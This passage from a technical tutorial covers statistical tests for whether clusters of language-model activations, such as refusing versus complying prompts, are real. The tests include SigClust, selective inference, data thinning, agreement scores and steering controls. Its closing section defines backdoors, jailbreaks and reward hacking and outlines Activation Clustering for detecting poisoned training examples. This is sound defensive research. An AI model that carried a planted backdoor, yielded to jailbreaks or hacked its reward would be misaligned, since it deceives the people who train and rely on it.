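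The combined method avoids false positives but can miss real groups. At a squared gap of 81, splitting the 40 prompts removes about 3.1% of the total squared distance, compared with about 2.9% in pure unit noise. That small difference would usually be significant if the researcher knew the true variances. But in data simulated with hard-thresholded variances, splitting removes about 5%, so the real groups look weaker than chance and the combined method would miss them.

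The choice of variance estimate can also decide the result on real data. Huang and colleagues compared two types of brain tumour, Mesenchymal and Classical, using data on 2,727 genes. The p-value was 0.93 with the unadjusted sample variances and 0.00008 with the combined method.

Language model researchers can often avoid this problem by recording activations for several thousand other prompts, which is much easier than finding more patients. They can then estimate the variances from the larger set, provided its topics and formats resemble those of the 40 prompts.

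### Trees and unequal groups

*Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* extends SigClust to trees of merged groups. It first tests the last merge, which joins the whole dataset, and tests a lower merge only if the test above it rejected the hypothesis that the data came from a single Gaussian. The significance level is lower for smaller branches. With 40 prompts, the first test would use 5% and a test on a branch of 20 would use 2.4%.

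Testing starts at the top of the tree because half of a Gaussian isn't Gaussian, so a test inside one half could correctly reject a single Gaussian without finding a meaningful cluster. The procedure also needs enough data for each test, and its simulations tested no branch with fewer than ten members.

SigClust works poorly when one group is much smaller than the other, because a few points contribute little to the total squared distance. *Powerful significance testing for unbalanced clusters* (Keefe and Marron, 2023) gives small groups more influence by dividing each group's sums of squares by a power of its size. In a simulated example with a stretched cloud of 60 points and two outliers, the ordinary index was about one standard deviation weaker than the null model's average, while the weighted index was 4.0 standard deviations stronger with a power of 0.25 and 7.2 stronger with a power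 of 0.5.

This version would suit a set in which the model refuses only five of 40 prompts. Keefe and Marron recommend trying powers of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 and using the one with the strongest result. Picking the best of three raises the chance of a false positive, so a researcher should also pick the best of three in every simulated dataset.

They also point out that SigClust is strictly valid only if the same procedure clusters the real and simulated data. If someone picks out groups by eye on a plot, no program can repeat that step in the simulations. They still accept hand-picked groups whose index is stronger than every simulated one, because only the simulated groups come from a search for the strongest index.

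### Rejecting one Gaussian doesn't prove there are two groups

SigClust tests whether data come from a single Gaussian, so it can reject data that contain no groups. Huang and colleagues note that it rejects points spread evenly over a disc. With activations, a rejection could come from a few extreme prompts, or from a mixture of prompts with large and small activation values but the same mean.

SigClust can also miss a real difference. If two equal groups lie one standard deviation apart along an axis, splitting the data between them explains 64.2% of the variance along it, barely more than the 63.7% explained by splitting a single bell curve in half. The figure rises to 68% at two standard deviations and 81% at four. In *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data*, Lu and Qiao (2018) tested two groups one standard deviation apart and got a p-value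 of 0.296 from SigClust, while a test that used the labels easily detected the difference.

A difference can be important even when a test finds no separate clusters. In breast cancer data, Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the subtypes Luminal A and Luminal B form separate clusters, and they describe the two as parts of one stretched cloud with an important clinical division inside it. A model's tendency to refuse could likewise increase gradually along one axis, with no gap between refusals and other responses.

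### Tests that don't assume a Gaussian

Valk and Cybis (2018), in *U-Statistical Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, score a split of the data into two groups by comparing the average distance between the groups with the average distance within them. Their test covers every possible split, about 550 billion for 40 prompts. They treat the scores as independent draws from a bell curve and calculate how large the highest would be by chance.

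With 40 simulated points in 500 to 2,000 dimensions, the corrected version gave false positives 2–3% of the time. In 500 dimensions, it detected two groups in 98% of trials when the squared gap between them was 31. That squared gap is 2.2 times the threshold for principal components, about the same ratio as for a squared gap of 81 in the running example.

But the simulations used equal, independent noise in every dimension, and the test depends on having many more dimensions than points. With 100 points in 500 dimensions, the false-positive rate was 49%. Activations with an effective dimension of 50 could cause the same problem, even in a model with 4,096 neurons.

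Clusterability tests check whether data have more than one peak. In *Sparse clusterability*, Laborde, Stewart and colleagues (2023) reduce the data to one dimension, using the first principal component, a sparse version of it, or the distances between all pairs of points. They then apply either the dip test or Silverman's test. The dip test measures how far the data are from the nearest single-peaked distribution, and Silverman's test measures how much the data must be smoothed to leave only one peak.

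On simulated data with a single cluster, in up to 50,000 dimensions, all these tests kept false positives close to or below 5%. But none detected the four labelled groups among 50 brain tumours or the three among 108 lung tumours, which overlapped visibly on plots.

For prompts, scores on the first principal component are better to test than pairwise distances. When the squared gap between two groups is 81, distances within groups overlap almost completely with distances between them, while the scores form two peaks about 3.2 standard deviations apart. A test on only 40 scores could still miss those peaks.

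Looking for two peaks along the line between the cluster means is a poor test, because random groups produce them too. If the activations for 40 prompts are unit-variance noise and we split the prompts into two groups at random, their positions along that line still form two peaks about 20 standard deviations apart. This happens because each prompt pulls its own group's mean towards it, as it also does when k-means gets stuck.

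### Choosing a null model for activations

The null model described earlier for choosing components, which shuffles each neuron's values separately, can make correlated noise look like groups. Suppose the activations come from one Gaussian whose noise is spread equally over 50 directions. Splitting 40 prompts along the first component would remove about 6.5% of the squared distance. After shuffling, such a split would remove only about 2.9%, so the original data would look strongly clustered even though they contain no groups.

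A Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations preserves their correlations. SigClust uses it as its null model, and it works well if the researcher can estimate the variances from a larger set. But it can't reproduce the few extreme values and uneven mixtures of topics of real prompts.

Prompts without the behavioural contrast can keep the topics, lengths and templates of the original 40. For example, a researcher could collect several hundred requests that match the originals in these ways but that the model carries out, then repeatedly draw 40 and cluster them. If these sets split as strongly as the original one, differences between refusing and complying aren't needed to explain the clusters. Some of the requests should be harmful ones that the model accepts, because otherwise the comparison would remove variation in harmfulness as well as in refusal.

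The last option is to run the original prompts through a network with the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers deliberately left out the correction for testing many regions.

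In one paper, probes trained on activations from each layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film reviews much better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes trained on 100 randomly initialised versions of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those trained on the middle layers did significantly better than the randomly initialised versions.

A random network can succeed because different words still produce different activations, so some information about a text survives. In another test, a probe used the internal representations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the locations of places from their names. It explained about 45% of the variance using the model's learned word representations before any layers had processed them, and about 38% after they passed through layers with random weights. The probe did clearly better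 on the final layers of the fully trained model.

These experiments tested probes, but the same comparison is useful for clusters. If a random network produces the same two groups, the words and format of the prompts are enough to explain them. If those groups also match the trained model's refusals, wording predicts refusal in this set of prompts. The trained model may still represent refusal, but the clusters aren't evidence that it does.

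Another suggestion in the paper, rotating the activations randomly, doesn't work as a null model here, because it leaves the inner-product table unchanged.

### Selective inference

Selective inference tests the groups on the same data used to find them, while accounting for how the algorithm chose them. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) defines the p-value as the probability of a difference in means at least as large as the observed one if the true means were equal, considering only datasets in which the algorithm would have found the same clusters.

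Chen and Witten make this practical for k-means. They slide two clusters together or apart along the line between their means and find the distances at which every step of k-means gives the same assignments. In one example with 30 points from three real groups, two cluster means were 4.37 apart, and k-means found the same clusters at any distance above 3.59. If each cluster had ten points, an ordinary test would give a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻²¹, while the selective test would give about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is still significant.

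The test assumes that the prompts are independent and the noise is normal, with the same known variance in every direction. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extends it to unknown variances and to several pairs of clusters. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) develops a version for one feature, which can be used to test whether a particular neuron differs between the clusters. A researcher who tests all 4,096 neurons this way has to correct for the number of tests, because about 205 would still pass a 5% test by chance.

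Noise in activations is rarely equal in every direction. If the noise has an effective dimension of 50 but the test assumes 4,096 equal directions, the squared distance between two fixed groups' means varies nine times as much as it would under that assumption. The p-value also accounts only for the clustering step, not for any earlier choice of a layer or a few principal components that the researcher made using the same data.

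Even a valid rejection may not show that the prompts form separate groups. Chen and Witten's model allows each prompt to have its own true mean. If prompts vary smoothly from short to long, the short half and the long half have different means, and the test can correctly detect that difference.

### Data thinning

Data thinning splits each activation vector into two noisy versions instead of splitting the set of prompts. Suppose a vector x contains normal noise with covariance Σ. The researcher draws new noise z with the same covariance and computes

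x₁ = x + z and x₂ = x − z

Both versions have the same true mean, and their noise is independent because the contributions of x and z to the covariance cancel. The researcher clusters the first versions and tests the resulting groups on the second versions. Each prompt keeps the group assigned from its first version, so its second version doesn't affect the grouping. This avoids the problem with setting prompts aside.

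But each version has twice the noise variance. In the running example, this effectively halves the squared gap from 81 to 40.5, which is right at the threshold where clustering does no better than guessing. The versions can be unequal, but giving 90% of the information to the clustering step leaves an effective squared gap of only about 8 for the test.

Thinning also requires knowing the covariance of the noise. If the researcher adds too little noise, the two versions remain correlated, and the test is again biased towards the groups that the clustering found. Forty prompts are too few to estimate the covariance well, so thinning is practical only with a much larger reference set.

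Two wordings of the same request are not a substitute because they share much of their noise, so a meaningless split found in one set of wordings can reappear in the other.

### Resampling and fresh prompts

Researchers often judge clusters by whether they reappear when the data change slightly. The bootstrap is awkward for clustering because it repeats prompts. A bootstrap sample of 40 drawn from 40 prompts would contain only about 25 different ones, and each repeated prompt would be at distance zero from its copy, which can create small artificial clusters. Drawing, say, 30 of the 40 without repeats is better. But two such samples share 22 or 23 prompts on average, so clusters caused by noise in those prompts can reappear too. The researcher therefore needs to run the same resampling on data without groups for comparison.

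A program called pvclust resamples the columns instead, which here would be the neurons. Valk and Cybis tested it on three groups of 30 points in 2,500 dimensions. When the groups were closest together, it found an average of 13.6 clusters, and its adjusted Rand index was 0.03.

If neurons were correlated, the same meaningless clusters would keep reappearing when the neurons were resampled, because thousands of neurons would share the same noise. For example, if unit-variance neurons share noise from 50 directions, inner products between prompts typically differ from zero by about 579, but resampling the neurons changes them by only about 64.

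Testing on new prompts is stronger evidence. The researcher sorts 40 new prompts using the direction and cutoff from the first 40, then clusters the new prompts separately. At a squared gap of 81, the two groupings should agree on about 89% of the new prompts. If both sets were unit noise, the groupings would agree on 27 or more of the 40 only about 4% of the time, even with the groups matched to maximise agreement.

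A stretched cloud of activations with no separate groups can also pass this test. If one axis holds nearly all the variance, both sets of prompts will give almost the same direction and a cut near the middle. The two groupings will then agree on roughly nine in ten prompts, about as many as when there are two real groups. The axis might be prompt length, or the degree of harm in requests that range from mild to severe. Either way, the split is reproducible, but where it divides the cloud is arbitrary.

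Clusters caused by a nuisance variable are just as stable as those that reflect real behaviour. If the fresh prompts also end randomly in "Banana" or "Shed", the same two clusters will reappear. New topics and templates make the test more demanding, but they can't remove a nuisance variable that both sets of prompts share.

### An order for testing 40 prompts

The researcher should fix the layer, token, scaling and clustering procedure before starting, or include any search over them in every simulation. They can then apply the tests in this order:

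| Test | What it means if the clusters fail |
|---|---|
| Compare the cluster index with simulations from one Gaussian, with variances estimated from a larger set of prompts | Chance can explain the split. There may still be groups that 40 prompts are too few to show. |
| Remove the most extreme one or two prompts and cluster again | The clusters depended on unusual prompts. Check them for errors or odd formatting. |
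| Look for two peaks in the first component scores | The split may divide a continuum, or there may be too few scores to show the peaks. |
| Sort 40 fresh prompts with the saved direction and compare with their own clusters | The split may be specific to the original prompts, or the estimated direction may be too poor to reuse. |
| Cluster sets of 40 prompts that all get the same kind of response | Topic, format or another nuisance variable can produce a split this strong. |
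| Run the original prompts through randomly initialised networks | If the same groups appear, the wording or format of the prompts can explain them. |

The first test comes early because it needs no behaviour labels and shows whether there is anything to explain. If the clusters fail it, collecting more independent prompts is usually more useful than trying another algorithm. The test for two peaks has too little power at this sample size to rule out groups. If the clusters fail that test, the analysis can still continue, but the report should describe the result differently, for example as "a split along one axis" instead of "two clusters".

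Testing clusters against several null models increases the chance of a false positive if researchers report only the one that the clusters beat, but not if they require the clusters to pass every test.

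## Comparing clusters with known behaviours

Clusters that are stronger than chance may still be unrelated to whether the model refuses. To check, a researcher compares them with labels for what the model did. It is best to finish labelling before looking at the clusters, because borderline responses are easy to label in whichever way fits the clusters.

### Labelling the responses

A behaviour label describes the model's output, not the prompt. If the model answers a harmful request, the label is "complied". The researcher also needs a written rule for ambiguous cases, such as a response that declines and then gives half the instructions. Responses that fit no category need a separate label.

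In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) asked seven language models to name the emotion in Reddit comments. When the models could answer freely, 19–49% of their answers matched none of the dataset's 28 labels, even after allowing for synonyms. One model answered "Positive Emotional State" for the comment "Btw–I love your flair!", which is labelled "love". Iyer and colleagues counted unmatched answers as errors but note that some were sensible terms outside the list. Giving the models the list reduced the unmatched share to 1–19%, so the error rate depended partly on how the researchers asked.

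Large studies use another language model as the grader, which makes errors of its own. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a model to sort 141,377 sentences of an agent's reasoning into four categories, and compared its labels with their own blind labels for 152 sentences. The grader's precision, the share of its labels that the researchers agreed with, was 0.91 for sentences that state a conclusion but only 0.32 for sentences that check earlier work. They treat the results for sentences that check earlier work as exploratory.

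Random grading errors make good clusters look worse. If clusters match the true behaviour perfectly and the grader mislabels 10% of the prompts, the measured accuracy is 90%. In general, if the clusters are right for a share a of the prompts and the grader is wrong for a share e,

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If the grader's error rate e is 10%, a measured accuracy of 80% corresponds to a true accuracy of 87.5%. This correction works only if the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the clusters. A grader that tends to label short responses as refusals can make clusters based on length look like clusters based on refusal. With 40 prompts, two people can each read every response independently, which is safer than correcting for a grader's mistakes.

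### Prompts that get both responses

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Suppose 30 of the 40 prompts always get the same response, and the other ten get their usual response 70% of the time. If the labels come from one run, even clusters that match every prompt's usual response will agree with only 92.5% of the labels on average.

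Turning off the randomness doesn't solve this, because the most likely output can be unrepresentative. Okcu and colleagues asked their agent 132 questions, covering 33 situations, about whether a key was next to it in a given direction. The agent was right 67.4% of the time when it always took the most likely token, and 97.0% of the time when they sampled ten answers per question and took the most common.

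The researcher might run each prompt repeatedly and label it "refused" if the model refuses in at least 80% of runs, "complied" if it refuses in at most 20%, and "mixed" otherwise. These labels are less reliable with few runs. A prompt that the model refuses half the time has an 11% chance of being labelled "refused" or "complied" after ten runs, but only about a 1% chance after 20.

Leaving out the mixed prompts makes the groups look more distinct than they are, so the researcher should also report where those prompts fall. If the model's tendency to refuse varies smoothly along an axis, the mixed prompts will lie between the two groups, and a correlation between refusal rates and first component scores across prompts will describe the data better than a comparison of clusters.

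### Measuring agreement

Suppose the clusters hold 20 prompts each and match the behaviour for 16 of the 20 refusals and 16 of the 20 other responses:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 16 | 4 |
| Complied | 4 | 16 |

Accuracy after matching is the simplest score. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the researcher pairs clusters with behaviours in whichever way gives the most matches. Here, 32 of the 40 prompts match, or 80%. Choosing the pairing with the most matches means accuracy can't fall below 50%, and random equal splits of the 40 prompts average about 56%.

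Accuracy is misleading when the groups are unequal in size. Suppose the model refuses only five of the 40 prompts, and the algorithm puts one unusual prompt, which the model answered, in a cluster by itself. Labelling the large cluster "complied" and the small one "refused" gives 34 correct out of 40, or 85%, although the clusters don't separate refusals from answers.

The adjusted Rand index avoids this by counting pairs of prompts. In the table above, 252 pairs share both a cluster and a behaviour. Random clusters of the same sizes would average about 185 such pairs, and a perfect match would give 380, so

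adjusted Rand index = (252 − 185) / (380 − 185) = 0.34

For the cluster with one unusual prompt, the index is −0.04.

Mutual information measures how much knowing a prompt's cluster reduces uncertainty about its behaviour. In the 16-of-20 example it is 0.28 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to specify one of two equally common behaviours. Normalised mutual information divides it by the average uncertainty (entropy) of the two groupings, which also gives 0.28 here. Neither version allows for chance. Adjusted mutual information does, and *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) gives the formula as

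AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (larger entropy − expected MI)

where the expected value is for random groupings. In the example, it is 0.26.

The adjustment matters most with few prompts and many clusters. If we assigned 40 prompts at random to 12 clusters of three or four and compared the clusters with four equally common behaviours, normalised mutual information would average about 0.28. That is as high as the score for the 80% match, even though the random clusters have no real relationship to the behaviours.

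### How often chance does as well

A random split of the 40 prompts into two sets of 20 would match at least 16 of 20 in each group, in either direction, with probability 0.00036. We get this by counting the possible splits.

| Correct in each group of 20 | Accuracy | Adjusted Rand index | Adjusted mutual information | Chance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 70% | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.026 |
| 16 | 80% | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.00036 |
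| 18 | 90% | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.0000005 |

An index of 0.34 is strong evidence of some relationship, even though it looks low on a scale that runs to 1. For unequal clusters, the researcher can shuffle the labels many times and count how often the shuffled labels match the clusters at least as well as the real labels do.

The same accuracy is much weaker evidence with fewer prompts. With 12 prompts, six of each behaviour, a random equal split reaches 83% accuracy (five of six right in each group) or better 8% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, which different wordings of the same request are not. Eight requests in five wordings each should therefore be counted as eight prompts rather than 40. If four of the eight requests are refused, even a perfect match would have a 1/35 (0.029) probability of occurring by chance.

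### Many attempts

A researcher might try 32 layers, three ways of combining tokens and five settings for scaling and components, or 480 combinations in total. The chance that at least one random split matches 16 of 20 in each group is at most 480 × 0.00036, or about 17%. The true chance is lower because neighbouring layers give similar clusters. If the best combination gets 17 of 20 right in each group, the upper bound falls to about 1%; 16 of 20 is not enough to bring it below 5%.

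Shuffling the labels gives a more exact answer and takes little computation here, because the clusters don't depend on the labels. The researcher can compute all 480 groupings once, then shuffle the labels 10,000 times and record the best agreement among the 480 for each shuffle. The best agreement with the real labels then has to exceed most of those values. This accounts for the similarity between layers, provided the 480 groupings include every combination the researcher tried.

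Choosing the number of clusters can also involve a hidden search for a match with behaviour. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) reduced vectors of 4,544 values to 100 principal components and ran k-means. It chose the number of clusters by looking at how close each cluster's hallucination rate was to 0% or 100%. Smaller clusters tend to be purer even when the grouping is random. For example, if we sorted 20 refusals and 20 other responses at random into 12 clusters and gave each cluster its majority label, about 72% of the responses would be labelled correctly. Even so, the paper reports no obvious pattern, only slightly higher hallucination rates in two clusters.

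That study also took vectors from five layers for each hallucinated response and from 32 layers for each of the other responses. Clusters that only grouped vectors by layer would therefore have different hallucination rates, unless the five layers were spread evenly through the model.

### Length, wording and topic

A topic difference alone can produce the result in the running example. Suppose 16 of the 20 refused prompts and four of the 20 answered prompts are about chemistry, and the rest are about computer security. Clusters that follow topic perfectly will then match whether the model refused or answered for 16 of the 20 prompts in each group, with an accuracy of 80% and a chance probability of 0.00036.

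The researcher can see this by looking within each topic. All the chemistry prompts are in one cluster, so the clusters don't separate refusals from answers among them. The researcher can account for topic when calculating chance by shuffling labels only within each topic. In this example, every such shuffle gives 80%, so the real result is no better than chance.

In a crossed design, each topic includes both behaviours, such as ten refusals and ten answers in chemistry and the same in security. If the clusters follow refusing, they should separate refusals from answers in both topics. When a topic's 20 prompts split into two clusters of ten, and one cluster contains 8 of the 10 refusals, the probability of a match at least this close by chance is 0.023. The same cluster should also contain most of the refusals in both topics. If it contains mostly refusals in chemistry but mostly answers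 in security, the clusters reflect something other than refusing.

To test prompt length, the researcher can split the prompts into a short half and a long half and score that split against the behaviour labels. Suppose the length split gets 28 of 40 right and the activation clusters get 32. The comparison depends only on the prompts where the two disagree. If the clusters are right on eight of these and length on four, chance alone would give the clusters eight or more of the 12 about 19% of the time, so there is little evidence that they add anything to length.

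Okcu and colleagues made a similar comparison with labels. They trained a predictor on activations to estimate how decided their agent was about its next move. The predictor's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, but a baseline that used only length reached 0.64.

Clustering text embeddings is a broader check. The researcher applies the same clustering method to vectors that represent the prompts' text, produced by a separate model that has no part in the refusals. As with a randomly initialised network, if these clusters match the refusals as well as the activation clusters do, the content of the prompts is enough to explain the result.

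Harmfulness is the hardest correlate of refusal to remove because it is usually the reason for refusing. The most informative prompts are harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues used these to tell grouping by harmfulness from grouping by refusal. A set of 40 prompts needs several of each kind, or we can't tell whether its clusters reflect refusing or recognising harm.

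### Assigning new prompts to the old clusters

New prompts give a cleaner test if the researcher reuses the same layer, centring mean, component directions, cluster centres and choice of which cluster represents refusal. The researcher then assigns each new prompt to the cluster with the nearest centre.

This removes the choice of how to match clusters with behaviours, so the probability of getting 16 of 20 in each group by chance halves to 0.00018. It also removes the need to correct for trying 480 combinations, as long as the researcher tests only the best one. The new prompts should also have new topics and templates.

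*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) clusters representations of a model's solutions to mathematics problems without labels for source, skill or correctness. It then keeps the clusters fixed and compares prompts that control the solution method with prompts that only paraphrase the problem. If the clusters reflect the solution method, changing the method should move a solution to another cluster more often than paraphrasing the problem does.

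The same design would suit refusals. For each request, the researcher writes one version that changes whether the model refuses and another that changes as many words but not whether it refuses. If the clusters reflect refusal, the first version should fall in a different cluster from the original request, and the second should fall in the same one.

Finding similar clusters in new samples is weaker evidence that they reflect real behaviour. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared 500 test prompts with 500 training examples in each of eight random samples. The same clusters kept appearing, including one for harmful compliance and one for preferring refusals. The researchers judged this by eye, and all the samples came from the same pool. This makes sampling noise an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out nuisance variation.

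### Why a probe can succeed where clustering fails

K-means follows the largest differences between prompts, while a probe trained on labels can ignore larger differences that are unrelated to them.

In the earlier example, the gap is 20 between the two topics and 10 between the two behaviours. If the 40 prompts are divided evenly among the four combinations, k-means with two clusters splits them by topic and gets 50% accuracy on behaviour. A simple probe subtracts the average vector of the answered prompts from that of the refused ones. Each average contains both topics equally, so the topic difference cancels. With unit noise in 4,096 dimensions, this probe should classify the behaviour of about 98% of new prompts correctly.

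Probes also work better than clustering when a behaviour varies by degree or when many categories overlap. A probe needs only a direction along which the categories differ on average, while clustering needs them to form separate groups. If a probe succeeds on new prompts and clustering fails, the model's activations contain information about the behaviour, but other differences between the prompts have a larger effect on the activations.

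### Four comparisons with labels

Two further studies tested groupings against known categories. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) covers true and false statements, and *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) covers different tasks.

| Study | What it grouped | Sample | Match with labels |
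|---|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues | Activations at the end of a prompt | 36,308 comments, seven models | Adjusted mutual information of 0.17–0.21 with 28 emotions |
| Okcu and colleagues | Average activations for a sentence of reasoning | 25,000 sentences from 95 runs, one model | Normalised mutual information of 0.131 with the role of the sentence |
| Long and colleagues | Activations just before a "True" or "False" answer | 1,496 statements about cities; 4,450 and 31,960 open-domain claims | Clear separation for cities, none for the other two |
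| Rai and colleagues | Estimated contributions of the model's connections | About 1,000 examples per mixture, three models | Every cluster from mixed tasks held one task |

All of these studies use much more data than 40 prompts, so they show what clusters tend to reflect when data are plentiful. The agent study is smaller than it looks, because its 25,000 sentences come from 95 runs in a single maze.

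#### Emotions

In all seven models, the silhouette score was highest with two clusters. These roughly matched positive and negative emotion, with a balanced accuracy of 78–84%. With 28 clusters, two comments with the same fine-grained label fell in the same cluster only 14–18% of the time. The rate was 5–6% for comments with different labels from the same family, such as fear and nervousness, and about 3% for comments with unrelated labels.

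Probes could still recover much of the finer detail. On held-out comments, they scored 0.36–0.40 across the 28 emotions on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common categories equally. The models' own answers scored at most 0.29, even when the prompt listed the labels.

How the researchers read the activations mattered as much as which model they used. In the smallest model, adjusted mutual information was 0.171 at the last position and 0.045 when they averaged over the comment's tokens. It was 0.106 without an instruction to identify the emotion. A researcher who tried only the average could have concluded that the model barely organises text by emotion.

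The categories were also very unequal in size, with 12,823 neutral comments and only 39 labelled "grief", and k-means gives little weight to a group that small. Because the labels describe the comments, the study shows how closely clusters follow a property of the text but doesn't test whether they predict what a model will do.

#### An agent's reasoning

Okcu and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a text maze where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They averaged the 2,880 activation values over each sentence of its reasoning, reduced the averages to 100 principal components and grouped the sentences into 12 clusters with k-means. They didn't use HDBSCAN for the main analysis because it left 77.1% of the sentences unclustered.

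The normalised mutual information of 0.131 is low, but a score of 1 was not realistic. Even 12 equal clusters that fitted perfectly inside four equal categories would score only 0.72, and the grader's mistakes lower the score further. With 20,366 labelled sentences, chance adds almost nothing to the score. The link between the clusters and the sentences' roles is therefore real but weak, and the researchers refer to the clusters by number instead of naming them.

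The same clusters were more informative about decisions. The researchers interrupted the reasoning and forced an answer to find the point after which the agent's preferred move no longer changed. One cluster contained 14.0% of the sentences at that point, compared with 5.9% of sentences at matched positions in the same decisions. Matching positions matters because late sentences differ from early ones regardless.

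Some clusters were also more common when the preferred move changed, whether for better or worse. They seem to accompany changes of decision in general, so someone who looked only at changes for the worse could have mislabelled them "error" clusters. Other parts of the study are too small to support much. One result, in which the agent correctly reported a wall and then walked into it, comes from three decisions, and other comparisons use 13 and 15.

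#### True and false statements

Long and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of activations from Llama 3.1 8B. True and false statements of the form "The city of X is in country Y" began to separate at about layer 8 and were almost linearly separable by layer 14. True and false open-domain claims overlapped at every layer. "Separation" here means visible separation on the plots, because the researchers didn't run a clustering algorithm.

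The study suggests that longer and more varied sentences differ mostly in words and grammar, which then dominate the first components. This is plausible, since the city statements share one template and vary in little besides truth, but the study doesn't test it. The claims also differed in how often Llama's own answers were right, which was about 97% of the time on simple template statements and 76% on one of the open-domain sets. If the model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, its activations can't group by truth.

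The distinction may also lie in a later component. Probes trained on the template statements kept some accuracy on new material, with a best result of 86% at layer 16. That figure is an average over 14 datasets, 12 of which combine template statements with "and" or "or", so it is weak evidence of the probes' accuracy on the open-domain claims alone.

#### Tasks and circuits

Rai and colleagues grouped examples by which parts of the model produced the answer. For each example, they estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the correct output. This gave about 10,000 numbers per example in GPT-2 and about a million in Llama 3.1 8B. They then recorded only which connections contributed most, reduced this data to 20 principal components and ran k-means.

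The examples came from up to four tasks, such as adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. When the number of clusters was chosen from the data, the method made seven clusters in GPT-2, seven in Qwen2.5 7B and 11 in Llama. Each cluster contained examples from only one task.

This is the best match of the four, but it was also the easiest test. A sum and a sentence about boxes look so different that a text embedding would probably separate them too. The comparison with random groups doesn't rule this out.

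Variants of a single task are more informative. When the prompts differed only in which of eight boxes the question was about, the clusters isolated the first and last positions and mixed the middle ones. When the prompts differed in whether they had commas or full stops between the items, the clusters didn't separate the two versions at all, so they weren't simply following punctuation.

The researchers made these tests easier by setting the number of clusters to the true number of variants. When the method set the number automatically, it typically produced ten clusters where there were two or three variants. The method also needs the correct answer for each example and a contrasting prompt. Focusing on connections that affect the answer may remove much of the nuisance variation in ordinary activations, so the success doesn't carry over directly to clusters of activation vectors.

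### Changing the activations

A match between clusters and behaviour is only a correlation. To test whether the difference between the clusters affects behaviour, a researcher can subtract one cluster's mean from the other's, add a multiple of the result to the model's activations, and count how many responses change. If moving the activations towards the refusal cluster makes the model refuse requests it used to answer, something in that direction influences refusal.

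The count should be compared with the count for random directions of the same length, since any large change to the activations can disrupt a model. Okcu and colleagues added a direction associated with a particular move to their agent's activations. The agent switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. Replacing the activations for up to 12 tokens with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. Editing the text worked far better. Adding a sentence that recommended the agent's second choice changed its preference in 62.5% of cases when it was at least 95% sure, and in every case when it was less than 70% sure.

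The agent may still use this information even though steering failed. The researchers tested only certain layers and directions, and they had no direction already known to work in this model to check their method against. The directions they estimated may also be inaccurate, since they used only 40 prompts.

An intervention can change refusals even if the clusters aren't about refusing. The direction might represent harmfulness, which then leads the model to refuse. Steering along a direction for prompt length or topic from the same data is a useful second control. The effect may also be limited to some requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that sparse autoencoder features linked to refusal depend on context and don't act as fixed detectors.

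A successful intervention also does not show that a cluster has a single cause. Rai and colleagues looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections that reproduce the model's answers when the rest are disabled. They gave each circuit a score, where 1 means it matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than the model with all connections disabled.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
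|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed examples worked on both tasks, although each task's own circuit failed on the other task. Almost all of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. A researcher who saw only the last row might have concluded that one mechanism handles both tasks. Similarly, a direction that changes every refusal in a cluster could combine several reasons for refusing. Testing it on one kind of request at a time would help to tell them apart.

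## Results from backdoor, jailbreak and reward-hacking detection

Security researchers use clustering to look for behaviour that someone hid in a model or that the model picked up by accident. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain word or patch of pixels. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Reward hacking means scoring well in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The examples researchers want to find are often a small minority, unlike the 20 refusals among 40 prompts in the running example.

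### Clustering within one class

Activation Clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks for training examples to which an attacker has added a trigger and a false label. It works on classifiers:

1. Train the classifier on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. Run the training examples through it and record the activations in the last hidden layer.
3. Take one class label at a time and reduce the activations of its examples to a few dimensions.
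4. Split each class in two with k-means.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned. An unusually small cluster is one sign, and a high silhouette score, which compares distances within and between clusters, is another. The defender can also train a new classifier without the cluster and see whether it assigns the removed examples to a different class.

On images of handwritten digits, with about a tenth of a class poisoned, the method found nearly all the poisoned images.

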